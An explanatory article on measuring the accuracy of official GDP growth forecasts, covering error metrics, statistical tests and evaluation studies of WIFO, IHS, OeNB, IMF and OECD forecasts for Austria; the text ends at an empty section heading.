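# How accurate are official growth forecasts? Evaluations for Austria, the IMF and the OECD since the financial crisis

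## What a growth forecast is and how its error is measured

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. Real GDP measures this output at constant prices, so that price increases do not count as growth. A growth forecast predicts the percentage by which real GDP will change from one calendar year to the next. Governments use these forecasts to draw up budgets, and central banks and companies use them to plan. Once the statistical office has published the year's accounts, anyone can compare the forecast with the outcome.

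*An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) is the fifth study in a series on the forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that began in 1988. How accurate a forecaster appears in such a study depends partly on the evaluator's choices: which of the many forecasts for a given year to use, which version of the outcome to compare it with, and how to combine the errors.

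### Who forecasts growth, and when

Austria has two main forecasting institutes, the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO) and the Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS). Its central bank, the Oesterreichische Nationalbank (OeNB), also publishes forecasts for the country, as do the European Commission, the IMF and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Consensus forecast provides a private benchmark for many economies. To produce it, the firm Consensus Economics polls banks and research houses and publishes the average of their answers.

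| Forecaster | Usual publication dates |
|---|---|
| WIFO and IHS | March, June, September and December, on the same day |
| OeNB | June and December; four times a year since 2024 |
| European Commission | May and November, with interim forecasts in between |
| OECD (*Economic Outlook*) | May and November; interim updates omit Austria |
| IMF (*World Economic Outlook*, WEO) | April and October; the January and July updates omit Austria |
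| Consensus Economics | Monthly |

Differences in timing affect any comparison of forecasts. Scheiblecker (2025), in *The Quality of Economic Forecasts in Times of Extraordinary Crises*, points out that a body with two forecasts a year reacts late when a shock falls between them, but can also gain from waiting until the situation is clearer. Forecasters also differ in how long before publication they stop taking in new data. WIFO and IHS stop about a week before, according to Fortin, Koch and Weyerstrass (2019), in *Evaluation of economic forecasts for Austria*. The gap is longer at the OeNB and the international bodies, which have to fit many countries' forecasts together.

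The institutions also do not all forecast quite the same measure of growth. WIFO and IHS forecast growth in the original annual series. The OeNB, as part of the euro area's system of central banks, forecasts growth in a series adjusted for the number of working days. In a year with unusually many or few working days, two forecasters could hold the same view of the economy and still publish different figures.

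### Models, judgment and assumptions

At all of these institutions, a forecast is more than the output of a model. *The Use of Models in Producing OECD Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Turner, 2016) gives the best account of the process. Turner headed the division responsible for most of the OECD's models. A forecasting round at the OECD takes seven to eight weeks and opens with a meeting where economists review new data and changes in commodity prices, exchange rates and policy since the last forecast. The OECD estimates how those changes affect GDP using NiGEM, a large global model it rents from a British research institute.

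The "country desks", economists who each follow a particular economy, then take over. A desk typically forecasts about 60 quarterly variables. Accounting identities generate another 150 or so, and central assumptions fix about 60 more. An equation or rule of thumb gives the desk a value for over half of the variables it forecasts, but the desk is free to ignore it. Colleagues question the draft closely, and the desks revise it. Delegates from the member countries, most often from finance ministries, then compare it with their national forecasts, and the desks revise it again before publication.

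For the current quarter and the next, the OECD also uses nowcasting models, which estimate GDP growth from monthly indicators before the official figure is available. The indicators include surveys of business and consumer sentiment and data on activity, such as industrial production and retail sales. For five large economies in normal times, Turner puts the 70 percent confidence band at 0.4 percentage points either side of the quarterly growth estimate before any data for the quarter have arrived. With a full set of monthly indicators, the band narrows only to 0.3 points either side.

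The IMF works from the bottom up too. Its country teams make forecasts using their own methods, and headquarters adds these together and sends them back to the teams until they are consistent, according to the question-and-answer page of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook (WEO)*. This approach benefits from local knowledge. However, *The WEO Forecasting Process*, part of a review by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, warns that in a purely bottom-up system different teams may make different assumptions about the world economy.

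The IMF bases its projections on common assumptions, which can matter as much as any model. Its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, based every projection on an average oil price of 82.22 dollars a barrel in 2026 and 75.97 in 2027. Six months later, with Iran still blocking the Strait of Hormuz, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumed 95.74 and 87.39 dollars. Both editions also assumed that real exchange rates would stay broadly constant and that governments would keep to their established policies. The April projections for Sudan made a bolder assumption, that the war there would be over by the end of the year.

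The scenarios the IMF published that April, listed in Newsquawk's *IMF World Economy Outlook*, show how much such assumptions can change a growth forecast. With oil at 82 dollars the world economy would grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, with oil at 100 dollars by 2.5 percent, and with oil at 110 dollars by 2.0 percent. The OECD based its own projection of 2.8 percent on a single scenario, described in its *General assessment of the macroeconomic situation*, in which energy prices decline in line with futures prices and Gulf production begins to return to normal from the third quarter of 2026.

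When a forecast like this is wrong, the fault may lie in the assumption, in the reasoning that led from it to GDP, or in both. The published error combines the two, so evaluators try to separate them afterwards, which matters for anyone who wants to improve the forecasts. Fortin and colleagues, for example, check whether mistakes about growth in the European Union, the oil price and the exchange rate carried over into the forecasts for Austria.

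### Why one year has many forecasts

Each institution forecasts the same year repeatedly. In the data that Fortin and colleagues use, WIFO and IHS each publish four forecasts of a typical year during the year before (the year-ahead forecasts) and four during the year itself (the current-year forecasts). Scheiblecker's comparison starts earlier, in December two years before the forecast year. The WEO forecasts up to five years ahead, so a given year eventually has twelve WEO forecasts, one from each spring and autumn over six years.

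The 2026 forecasts for Austria illustrate this sequence. In June the IHS raised its growth forecast by 0.3 percentage points to 0.8 percent, while WIFO kept its forecast at 0.9 percent (trend.at, *Wifo/IHS erwarten heuer BIP-Plus von bis zu 0,9 Prozent*, 2026). On 14 October, slightly later than the usual September date, both institutes confirmed those figures (trend.at, *BIP-Wachstum in Österreich trotz Iran-Krieg*, 2026). For 2027, WIFO raised its forecast by 0.2 points to 1.3 percent and the IHS stayed at 1.0 percent. Because the IHS revised its 2026 forecast, an evaluation of its accuracy must specify which version it uses.

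The distance that matters is the horizon, the time between the making of the forecast and the end of the period it is about. An October forecast of the current year has a horizon of about three months, an April forecast of the following year one of about 21. The short horizons are easier for a reason that has little to do with foresight. Annual growth compares the average level of GDP over four quarters with the average over the four quarters before. Write *q*₁ to *q*₄ for the growth rates of this year's quarters, each measured against the quarter before it, and *p*₂ to *p*₄ for those of last year's second to fourth quarters. Then annual growth *g* is approximately

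$$g \approx \frac{p_2 + 2p_3 + 3p_4 + 4q_1 + 3q_2 + 2q_3 + q_4}{4}$$

Last year's quarters account for six of the sixteen units of weight. An economy that grew by 0.5 percent in each of last year's last three quarters and then stopped growing would still record annual growth of about 0.75 percent this year. By December the forecaster also has estimates for this year's first three quarters. WIFO's *Leichtes Wachstum im III. Quartal 2026* (2026) reported slight growth in the first estimate for Austria's third quarter, published in October. Only the fourth quarter, with one-sixteenth of the weight, is then still unknown. Misjudging its growth by one percentage point would shift the annual figure by a quarter of a point, provided the statistical office does not revise the earlier quarters.

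Celasun and colleagues treat the IMF's autumn forecast for the current year as a cross between a forecast and a nowcast, because preliminary data for at least half the year are usually available by then. A forecaster who publishes in December should be more accurate than an equally skilled one who publishes in October. A fair comparison requires matching the horizons, or at least reporting how many weeks they differ by.

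### Which outcome counts

The GDP figure used to judge a forecast also changes. Statistical offices publish a first estimate within weeks and revise it for years as tax records and company surveys come in. The version of a statistic available on a given date is called a data vintage. Evaluators have to choose a vintage to compare forecasts with, and the main studies have chosen different ones.

The OECD's review of its forecasts for 2007–12 measures each year's actual growth by the figure in the following May's *Economic Outlook*. Lombardelli, then the OECD's chief economist, used the same rule in 2023. Celasun and colleagues use the figure in the following autumn's WEO. The Austrian studies use the first full annual accounts from Statistics Austria, published about nine months after the year ends. An earlier figure is available after three months, but it is based on the less complete quarterly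 accounts. Fortin and colleagues tried both and found very small differences.

Celasun and colleagues favour measuring errors against an early vintage of the data, even though later ones are closer to the truth. The latest data, they argue, would mix forecast errors with revisions, some of which reflect information or methods that nobody had at the time. However, Scheiblecker notes that even the autumn accounts are incomplete. For important industries, statisticians know output but not yet the inputs used to produce it, so they assume a ratio between the two. The survey that establishes the actual ratio arrives two years later, and the figures normally count as final only after their third publication. Scheiblecker adds that a good forecasting model may well come closer to the third figure than to the first, because it may capture economic relationships better than the assumed ratio does.

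Across the G7, the group of seven large rich economies, Turner estimates that the typical revision to GDP growth between one May and the next is about half the typical error of a current-year forecast. At short horizons, part of the apparent forecasting error is therefore uncertainty about past growth. Two forecasters whose errors differ by a tenth of a percentage point could well switch rank if the evaluator used a different data vintage.

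### Measuring the size of the errors

Let *A* be the outcome and *F* the forecast for year *t*. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, in percentage points:

$$e_t = A_t - F_t$$

A negative error means that growth was lower than forecast. Celasun and colleagues and the OECD both use this definition. Fortin and colleagues instead subtract actual growth from the forecast, so their signs have to be reversed before their errors can be compared with the others.

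Take an invented forecaster with a record of four years, the third of them a crisis.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (percent) | 2.0 | 1.5 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| Forecast (percent) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error (points) | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.5 | +1.0 |
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.09 | 20.25 | 1.00 |

Averaging the errors with their signs gives the mean error. Over *n* years it is

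$$\bar e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t$$

Here it comes to −1.0: on average the forecaster overpredicted growth by a full point. Bias is the name for an average error that differs from zero. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so a forecaster can be free of bias and still far off every year. The mean absolute error (MAE) prevents the cancelling by ignoring the signs, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) by squaring the errors first:

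$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}$$

In the example, the MAE is 1.5 and the RMSE about 2.3. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large errors more weight. The crisis year accounts for three-quarters of the sum of absolute errors and 95 percent of the sum of squared errors.

Without the crisis year, the mean error becomes +0.2, the MAE 0.5 and the RMSE 0.6. Changing only the sample makes a poor forecaster who overpredicts growth look like a decent one who is slightly too cautious. Real evaluations also have to decide whether to include such years. Celasun and colleagues drop 2009 from their main calculations, along with years of major natural disasters and cross-border conflict, because they consider such outcomes essentially unpredictable and of little help in improving forecasts. But forecasts are also supposed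 to warn, and a warning would have been most useful in the years they drop. Reporting results with and without those years, as they do for their main findings, is sensible.

Both measures also give errors of +1 and −1 the same weight. Fortin and colleagues observe that a finance ministry may prefer a forecast on the low side, to avoid an unexpected shortfall in tax revenue. Judging such a forecast by its RMSE would hold it to a goal its makers did not have. The two measures are appropriate for WIFO and IHS, since both institutes aim to forecast as accurately as they can.

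An RMSE of 2.3 would be dreadful for a placid economy and respectable for a turbulent one. To allow for this, evaluators compare the forecaster with a naive forecast, one made by a simple rule. Theil's U2 uses the rule that growth will be the same as in the last known year:

$$U2 = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (A_t - F_t)^2}{\sum_t (A_t - A_{t-h})^2}}$$

Fortin and colleagues set *h* to 1 for current-year forecasts and to 2 for year-ahead ones, because a forecaster looking at next year does not yet have the result for this one. A value below one means that the forecaster beat the no-change rule. If the invented forecaster's forecasts are treated as current-year ones, they score about 0.57 over years 2 to 4. This score looks good mainly because the no-change rule fails twice in a crisis, first missing the slump and then predicting another one. Celasun and colleagues use a harder benchmark, the average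 of past growth. They recalculate it for each year from the data available at the time, since a forecaster in 2005 could not have known the average for 2004–17.

Directional accuracy drops the size of the error altogether. It is the share of years in which the forecaster was right about whether growth would rise or fall:

$$\text{DA} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sgn}(A_t - A_{t-1}) = \operatorname{sgn}(F_t - F_{t-1})\big]$$

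The bracket equals one when outcome and forecast moved in the same direction and zero when they did not. (Fortin and colleagues count an unchanged figure as a rise.) Our forecaster lowered the forecast in years 2 and 3 and raised it in year 4, and growth moved the same way each time. The forecaster therefore scores 100 percent, despite having expected 0.5 percent growth in a year when the economy shrank by 4 percent. Directional accuracy is misleading unless it is read alongside a measure of error size.

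### Tests: is it more than luck?

A mean error of −1.0 over four years may reflect systematic bias or chance. In the example, the standard error of that mean is about 1.2, so chance alone could easily have produced it. The formal tests check whether chance could also explain other patterns in the errors.

The oldest one in regular use goes back to Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz in 1969. It fits a straight line through the pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

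$$A_t = \alpha + \beta F_t + \varepsilon_t$$

If the forecasts are sound, the intercept α is zero and the slope β is one, so a forecast of 2 percent is followed on average by growth of 2 percent. The test is whether the estimates differ from these values by more than chance would explain. A slope above one means that the forecasts varied too little, and a slope below one means that they varied too much. For the four invented years, the slope is 2.9, but it drops to −0.1 without the crisis year. Four points are too few for a serious regression, but a single deep recession can also strongly affect the slope in a sample of fifteen or twenty.

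Fortin and colleagues also run a version with an extra term, γ*D*, where *D* is one in years when GDP lay below its trend and zero otherwise. If γ differs from zero, the forecaster's errors follow the business cycle. This is weaker evidence against the forecaster than it seems, because the trend comes from a statistical filter run over the whole period, and the forecaster could not have known for certain at the time which years would end up below it.

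What the forecaster could have known is the subject of efficiency. A forecast is efficient if nothing available when it was made would have predicted its error. To test this, the evaluator regresses the error on some piece of such information, *x*:

$$e_t = \delta + \theta x_t + u_t$$

and asks whether θ is zero. Celasun and colleagues try, among other things, the IMF's own forecasts for the United States, China and the euro area. If errors for, say, Mexico tend to be negative whenever the forecast for the United States is high, the Mexico desk could have done better with a number its colleagues had already produced. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression turns out to be a special case. Subtract the forecast from both sides and it becomes a regression of the error on the forecast itself, with θ equal to β − 1.

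Comparing two forecasters needs a different tool. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard one in 1995. Choose a loss function *L*, such as the squared error, and take the difference between the two forecasters' losses in each year. The statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

$$d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t}) \qquad\qquad DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\bar d)}}$$

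Errors at longer horizons overlap and so resemble one another from year to year, and the variance estimate has to allow for this. If the two sets of forecasts were equally good, a statistic above about 2 or below about -2 would be rare in large samples. A forecaster can have a much lower RMSE than another without the statistic reaching either value. If a rival of our invented forecaster made identical forecasts in every year except the third, and was closer in that year, the statistic would be about 1 however much closer the rival came. This is because a difference in a single year raises the average difference and its standard error by the same proportion.

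The less accurate of two forecasters may still know something the other does not. Encompassing tests look for that. In the form devised by Yock Chong and David Hendry in 1986, which Fortin and colleagues apply to the Austrian institutes, one institute's error is the variable to explain and the other's forecast is the explanation:

$$e_t^{\text{IHS}} = \alpha + \beta F_t^{\text{WIFO}} + \varepsilon_t$$

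If β is zero, WIFO's forecast would not have helped correct the IHS's errors, and the IHS forecast is said to encompass WIFO's. The evaluator then swaps the two institutes and runs the regression again. If each forecast helps correct the other's errors, a suitable combination of the two should be more accurate than either. The rival forecast can also come from a naive rule. In the version Turner describes, the evaluator regresses the outcome on an intercept, last year's growth and the official forecast. If last year's growth still helps explain the outcome once the official forecast is included, the forecasters did not use all the information it contains.

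## Austria, 1995–2017: two institutes forecasting the same number on the same day

WIFO and the IHS present their forecasts for Austria at a joint press conference four times a year. Fortin and colleagues chose these two institutes because comparing them avoids most of the usual complications. Both use the same definition of growth, have the same aim and stop taking in data at about the same time. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from their models, their judgment or luck.

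The study covers forecasts published between 1995 and 2017, normally eight from each institute for each year. For 1995 there are only current-year forecasts, and neither institute published a forecast in June 1997. Besides GDP, the study covers private consumption, investment, exports, imports, inflation and unemployment.

All three authors work at the IHS, so they are judging their own employer, which is common in the Austrian literature. Baumgartner was an economist at WIFO when he wrote *Evaluation of Macro-Economic Forecasts for Austria in the 1980s and 1990s* (2002), which covers WIFO, the IHS and the OECD over 1983–99. *Comparing the Predictive Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts for Austria* (Ragacs and Schneider, 2007) compares six institutions over 1998–2006. It was published in the OeNB's own journal and ranks the OeNB first at one of two horizons. Schuster has evaluated forecasts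 on behalf of the Fiscal Advisory Council, which monitors Austria's public finances and has its office at the OeNB. The first of these studies, from 2018, covers the same six institutions over 2005–17, and *Evaluation of economic forecasts for Austria – An update* (Schuster, 2021) extends the period to 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

### How the errors shrink

The GDP results of Fortin and colleagues, from the earliest forecast of a year to the last, are as follows.

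| Forecast made in | MAE, IHS / WIFO | RMSE, IHS / WIFO | Theil's U2, IHS / WIFO | Direction right, IHS / WIFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, year before | 1.20 / 1.20 | 1.67 / 1.61 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 41% / 41% |
| June, year before | 1.21 / 1.23 | 1.66 / 1.62 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 35% / 35% |
| September, year before | 1.01 / 0.97 | 1.43 / 1.38 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 32% / 50% |
| December, year before | 0.79 / 0.77 | 1.11 / 1.06 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 64% / 64% |
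| March, same year | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 0.40 | 77% / 77% |
| June, same year | 0.43 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 85% / 80% |
| September, same year | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.43 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.22 | 82% / 86% |
| December, same year | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 82% / 86% |

The forecasts do not improve between March and June of the year before the year they cover. Most of the improvement comes over the following twelve months. By December of the year itself, when only fourth-quarter data are missing, both institutes are still off by a third of a percentage point on average. Part of that error comes from revisions to the data for the first three quarters.

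At the long horizons the RMSE is well above the MAE, which suggests that a few very large errors account for much of the RMSE. One of these is probably the error for 2009, when Austrian GDP fell by 3.8 percent. For most of 2008, no forecast predicted a fall anywhere near that size. A forecast of 1.5 percent growth for 2009, for example, would have been off by 5.3 points, and that error alone would make up nearly half of the sum of squared errors behind an RMSE of 1.67. Fortin and colleagues repeat their analysis without 2009 and reach the same conclusions.

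Theil's U2 is below one throughout, so the forecasts beat the no-change rule at every horizon. The rule is easy to beat for year-ahead forecasts because it uses growth from two years before the year in question. If growth rates two years apart are unrelated, they typically differ by √2 times the standard deviation of growth. A forecaster who predicted the average growth rate every year would typically miss by one standard deviation, for a U2 of about 1/√2, or 0.71. The forecasts from March and June of the year before score between 0.68 and 0.71, hardly better than predicting the average, although nobody could have known the average for the whole period in advance. By December the score is below 0.5, and the forecasts clearly contain information about the particular year.

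The older Austrian data support the same conclusion more directly. In Baumgartner's sample, the correlation between the September forecasts for the next year and actual growth was 0.14 for WIFO and 0.01 for the IHS. Their RMSEs were 12 and 20 percent larger than the standard deviation of growth, so forecasting average growth every year would have been more accurate. The December forecasts were about as accurate as the average. Baumgartner describes the institutes' forecasts as clearly superior to naive ones, and they did beat the no-change rules in that study.

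The choice of rule matters in Ragacs and Schneider's study too. Their no-change rule uses growth in the current year even when the forecast is for the next one, although no forecaster had that figure yet. This makes the rule harder to beat. The six institutions' year-ahead forecasts have an average U2 of 0.96, and the IMF's, at 1.11, are less accurate than the rule. A U2 from this study is therefore not comparable with one from Fortin and colleagues, even though both are named after Theil.

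The directional results for the early forecasts look even worse. In March of the year before, both institutes were right in 41 percent of cases, or nine out of 22. Coin tosses would do that badly about a quarter of the time, so the forecasts gave no detectable guide to the direction, though they did not necessarily point the wrong way. The formula also penalises forecasters after a recession, because it compares each forecast with the one made in the same month a year earlier. Suppose an institute predicted normal growth for 2009 in March 2008, and weak growth for 2010 in March 2009. Because its forecast fell, it would get no credit for 2010 if growth rose from −3.8 percent in 2009 to above zero, even though it had predicted a recovery.

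Whether forecasts have improved over the decades is harder to judge. Baumgartner's results and those of Fortin and colleagues share four forecast dates.

| Forecast made in | MAE, 1983–99 (IHS / WIFO) | MAE, 1995–2017 | RMSE, 1983–99 | RMSE, 1995–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September, year before | 1.20 / 1.20 | 1.01 / 0.97 | 1.45 / 1.36 | 1.43 / 1.38 |
| December, year before | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 1.18 / 1.22 | 1.11 / 1.06 |
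| March, same year | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.71 / 0.81 |
| June, same year | 0.61 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.47 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.56 |

The average error is smaller in the later period at every forecast date, despite the financial crisis. The RMSE of the September forecasts is unchanged because it gives more weight to the one year in which the forecast was badly wrong. The two samples overlap in 1995–99, and Baumgartner measured outcomes by the preliminary accounts published in March rather than the autumn accounts, though this choice made little difference in that study either.

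### Telling the two institutes apart

Neither institute is clearly more accurate in the table of GDP results, and formal tests do not establish a difference. Fortin and colleagues apply the Diebold–Mariano test with squared errors at each of the eight horizons. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two forecasters were equally accurate. For GDP it ranges from 0.10 to 0.89. It is lowest for the March current-year forecasts, where the IHS had an RMSE of 0.71 and WIFO 0.81.

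Of the 56 comparisons across all seven variables, two have a p-value below 0.05. Both are for consumption forecasts made in December and favour WIFO. With 56 tests at that threshold, chance alone would produce two or three such results. With absolute errors instead of squared ones, no significant difference remains.

In Baumgartner's tables, whether the two institutes differ significantly in accuracy can depend on the loss function. For the December year-ahead forecasts of 1983–99, the IHS had an RMSE of 1.18 and WIFO 1.22. The p-value for the difference in accuracy is 0.001 with squared errors and 0.89 with absolute errors. With so few years, a single significant result is poor evidence that one institute forecasts better.

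For GDP, the encompassing tests show no evidence at any horizon that either institute had useful information the other lacked. For the other variables, the results seem to favour the IHS. Its forecasts would have helped correct WIFO's errors in 17 of the 56 cases, while WIFO's would have helped correct the IHS's errors in four.

This asymmetry is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test relates one institute's errors to the other's forecast, and the two forecasts are nearly the same. If WIFO's errors tend to be larger when its own forecast is high, they will also tend to be larger when the IHS's forecast is high, even if the IHS knows nothing that WIFO does not. For exports, each institute's errors in the December forecast for the following year and the March forecast for the current year were predictable from the other's forecast. At exactly those two dates, both institutes also failed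 the Mincer–Zarnowitz test, which uses only an institute's own forecasts. A weakness shared by both institutes' forecasts would explain both results.

Baumgartner reports a correlation of 0.88 between the September forecasts of WIFO and the IHS, but of 0.14 or less between those forecasts and the outcome. The two institutes' forecasts differ more in bad years. Fortin and colleagues report a correlation of −0.6 between actual growth and the gap between the two current-year forecasts, averaged over the four rounds. They interpret this as a sign that forecasters disagree most about how to assess a downturn, though one deep recession could account for much of the correlation.

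### Judging several variables together

A forecast is usually a package. An institute that expects strong growth will tend to expect high imports and low unemployment too, and testing each variable separately ignores these connections. Fortin and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of averages are:

$$M=\sqrt{(\bar F-\bar A)'\,W^{-1}(\bar F-\bar A)}$$

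Here $\bar F$ and $\bar A$ are lists of the average forecast and the average outcome for each variable, and $W$ contains the variances of the variables and the covariances between them. With a single variable, $M$ is the size of the mean error divided by the standard deviation. With several variables, a one-point miss counts less in a volatile variable such as exports than in a stable one such as consumption. Misses that fit the usual relationship between two variables, such as forecasts of exports and imports that are both too high, count less than misses that contradict it.

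For GDP, inflation and unemployment together, the distance falls from 0.44 for the IHS and 0.38 for WIFO in the earliest forecasts to 0.04 for both in the last. This is mainly because inflation and unemployment figures come out monthly, so by December the forecasters know nearly the whole year. For all seven variables, the distance falls only from 0.81 to 0.48 for the IHS and from 0.74 to 0.37 for WIFO. The difference between the institutes is not significant at any horizon.

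However, this version of the distance has a serious flaw as a measure of accuracy. It averages the forecasts and outcomes over all years before comparing them, so overpredictions and underpredictions cancel. A forecaster who was two points too high in half the years and two points too low in the other half would have a distance of zero. The formula therefore measures joint bias. It also behaves oddly for the IHS, whose joint distance for all seven variables rises slightly between the September and December current-year forecasts, although none of the separate RMSEs do.

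Another joint test relates each variable's error to the previous year's errors in all the variables in the group. If forecasts are good, past errors should not help predict later ones. With seven variables there are 21 separate hypotheses, so the significance threshold is adjusted for the number of tests. Only the December current-year forecasts pass for every group of variables at both institutes. Nearly all the failures arise because past errors in some variables help predict errors in another.

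For the earlier year-ahead forecasts, failing the test does not prove that the institutes were careless, even though the failures seem to contradict the good results for GDP alone. When an institute published its first forecast for 2010 in March 2009, it did not yet know how wrong its forecast for 2009 was, and anything unexpected in the rest of 2009 could affect the accuracy of both. Successive errors at this horizon would therefore be related even if the institutes used all available information perfectly. Failures in the current-year forecasts are stronger evidence of carelessness, because by then the institutes know most of the previous year's result. In March, for example, three of the 21 hypotheses fail for the IHS and four for WIFO.

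### The date matters more than the institution

The European Commission publishes its forecasts between the Austrian rounds, so a direct comparison would favour whichever side published later. Fortin and colleagues therefore order all the forecasts of a given year by date and test whether each is more accurate than the one before, whoever made it. The test is one-sided, with a lenient significance level of 10 percent.

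Forecasts of GDP growth published in the autumn before the forecast year were more accurate the later they appeared. The Commission's November forecast was significantly more accurate than either institute's September forecast, and both institutes' December forecasts were significantly more accurate than the Commission's. Accuracy did not clearly improve across the first three forecasts, published from March to June of the year before, and it improved little across the last three, published from September to December of the forecast year. The paper concludes that accuracy depends much more on the data available at the time than on who publishes the forecast.

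Baumgartner had dealt with the same problem by comparing the OECD with the Austrian institutes twice. The OECD had the advantage of publishing after the institutes' March and September forecasts, and its RMSE for year-ahead growth was slightly lower than theirs, at 1.33 compared with 1.36 for WIFO and 1.45 for the IHS. The institutes' December forecasts had lower RMSEs than the OECD's, at 1.22 for WIFO and 1.18 for the IHS. Baumgartner drew no firm conclusion about which was better at forecasting growth. For unemployment, however, both institutes had smaller errors than the OECD even when the OECD had later information, and Baumgartner suggested that the OECD could have done better by taking more account of their published figures.

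Ragacs and Schneider seem at first to find clearer differences. They compare WIFO, the IHS, the OeNB, the European Commission, the IMF and the OECD, using the June and December forecasts for the first two. For the current year, WIFO had the lowest RMSE, at 0.27, followed by the IHS at 0.35, the OeNB and the OECD at 0.42 each, the Commission at 0.45 and the IMF at 0.52. No international body was significantly better than a national one on any variable.

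But the international bodies published up to two or three months earlier. When Ragacs and Schneider use the two institutes' earlier forecasts instead, in a footnote, WIFO's RMSE rises to 0.42, level with the OeNB's and the OECD's, and the IHS's rises to 0.50, worse than the Commission's. WIFO also has an advantage because it compiles the quarterly accounts that Ragacs and Schneider use as the outcome, so it knows the latest figures in detail. Fortin and colleagues avoid this problem by using Statistics Austria's annual accounts.

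The OeNB had the most accurate year-ahead forecasts, with an RMSE of 1.02, against 1.08 for the IHS and 1.11 for WIFO. Later data cannot explain its lead, because it stopped taking in data earlier than either. Ragacs and Schneider find the lead significant over every institution except the IHS. However, each institution's 15 year-ahead forecasts cover only eight different years, and the paper counts a difference as significant if a one-sided test passes with either squared or absolute errors. Much of the lead may reflect a single good judgement, because the OeNB was more cautious than the others about 2002 and 2003, two years of slow growth in the same slump. Ragacs and Schneider warn that their period contains only one business cycle.

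A purely statistical model, which predicts GDP from its own past values and past prediction errors, was clearly worse than the institutions for the current year, with an RMSE of 0.66. For the year ahead, its RMSE of 1.05 was better than that of every institution except the OeNB, and its MAE of 0.81 was the lowest of all. The institutions' advantage was in forecasting the year already under way. Their forecasts were also close together. The highest and lowest for a given year differed by 0.4 points on average, less than half the average year-ahead error of 0.94 points.

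### Errors over the business cycle

Fortin and colleagues plot the errors of the March current-year forecasts against actual growth and find that both institutes overpredict growth in downturns and underpredict it in upturns. Ragacs and Schneider had found the same pattern at all six institutions. Growth in the boom years 2000 and 2006 was higher than forecast. When the economy slowed in 2001, every institution thought the slowdown was temporary, and they kept overpredicting growth until their final forecasts for 2003. Forecasts made two years ahead started at around 2.5 percent whatever the year and moved only gradually towards the outcome.

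Yet Fortin and colleagues find no significant bias in the GDP forecasts, even when the Mincer–Zarnowitz test includes a dummy for recession years. They conclude that the institutes make basically no systematic errors.

Part of the explanation is that the plot groups the errors by actual growth, which nobody knew in advance. Something is more likely to have gone unexpectedly wrong in years of weak growth, so even an ideal forecaster would look too optimistic in them. The original test instead relates outcomes to the forecast, which the institutes did know.

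The recession dummy is meant to bring the business cycle back into the analysis, but it does so crudely. It marks years with a negative output gap, when the level of GDP is below trend, which is strictly a downturn and not a recession, according to the paper's own footnote. Even "downturn" can be wrong, because an economy recovering from a slump can grow fast for years before GDP returns to trend. If trend growth is 2 percent, a forecaster who predicts 2 percent every year will be too low during such a recovery, in years the dummy marks as recession.

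| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth (percent) | 4 | 1 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Output gap (approximate, percent) | +2 | +1 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Recession dummy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecast error (points) | +2 | −1 | −5 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

This forecaster fails to predict any of the swings in growth. Its average error is −3 points in the two years of below-trend growth and +1.5 in the other four. Grouping the years by the dummy instead gives averages of only −0.7 and +0.7, because the dummy counts the first year of the slowdown as good and two years of strong recovery as bad.

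The dummy also relies on hindsight, because the trend, calculated with a smoothing method called the Hodrick–Prescott filter, depends partly on later years. Even an efficient forecaster's errors could therefore vary with the dummy. A significant result would hardly have shown that the institutes' forecasts were inefficient, and the absence of one is all the more likely to reflect a weak test.

The sample is also small. With 22 forecasts and an RMSE of 1.67, the standard error of the mean error is about 0.36 points, so an institute could have overpredicted growth by an average of half a point a year without the bias being statistically significant. The recession test has to estimate three coefficients from the same few years. Even so, its p-value for the IHS is 0.06 at each of the two longest horizons, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. For WIFO it is 0.14 and 0.12. These results are compatible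 with unbiased forecasts but also with a moderate bias that is too small to detect in 23 years of data, so they do not justify the paper's statement that the GDP forecasts are "always unbiased".

The sign of the average error also differs between studies. Baumgartner found that in 1983–99 WIFO, the IHS and the OECD all underpredicted growth in their year-ahead forecasts, by 0.14 to 0.24 percentage points. Since they had also tended to overpredict unemployment and inflation, Baumgartner suspected a preference for caution. In 1998–2006, all six institutions in Ragacs and Schneider's study overpredicted growth for the year ahead, by 0.44 points on average. A simpler explanation than a change in the forecasters' caution is that favourable surprises were more common in the first period.

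### Errors that come from abroad

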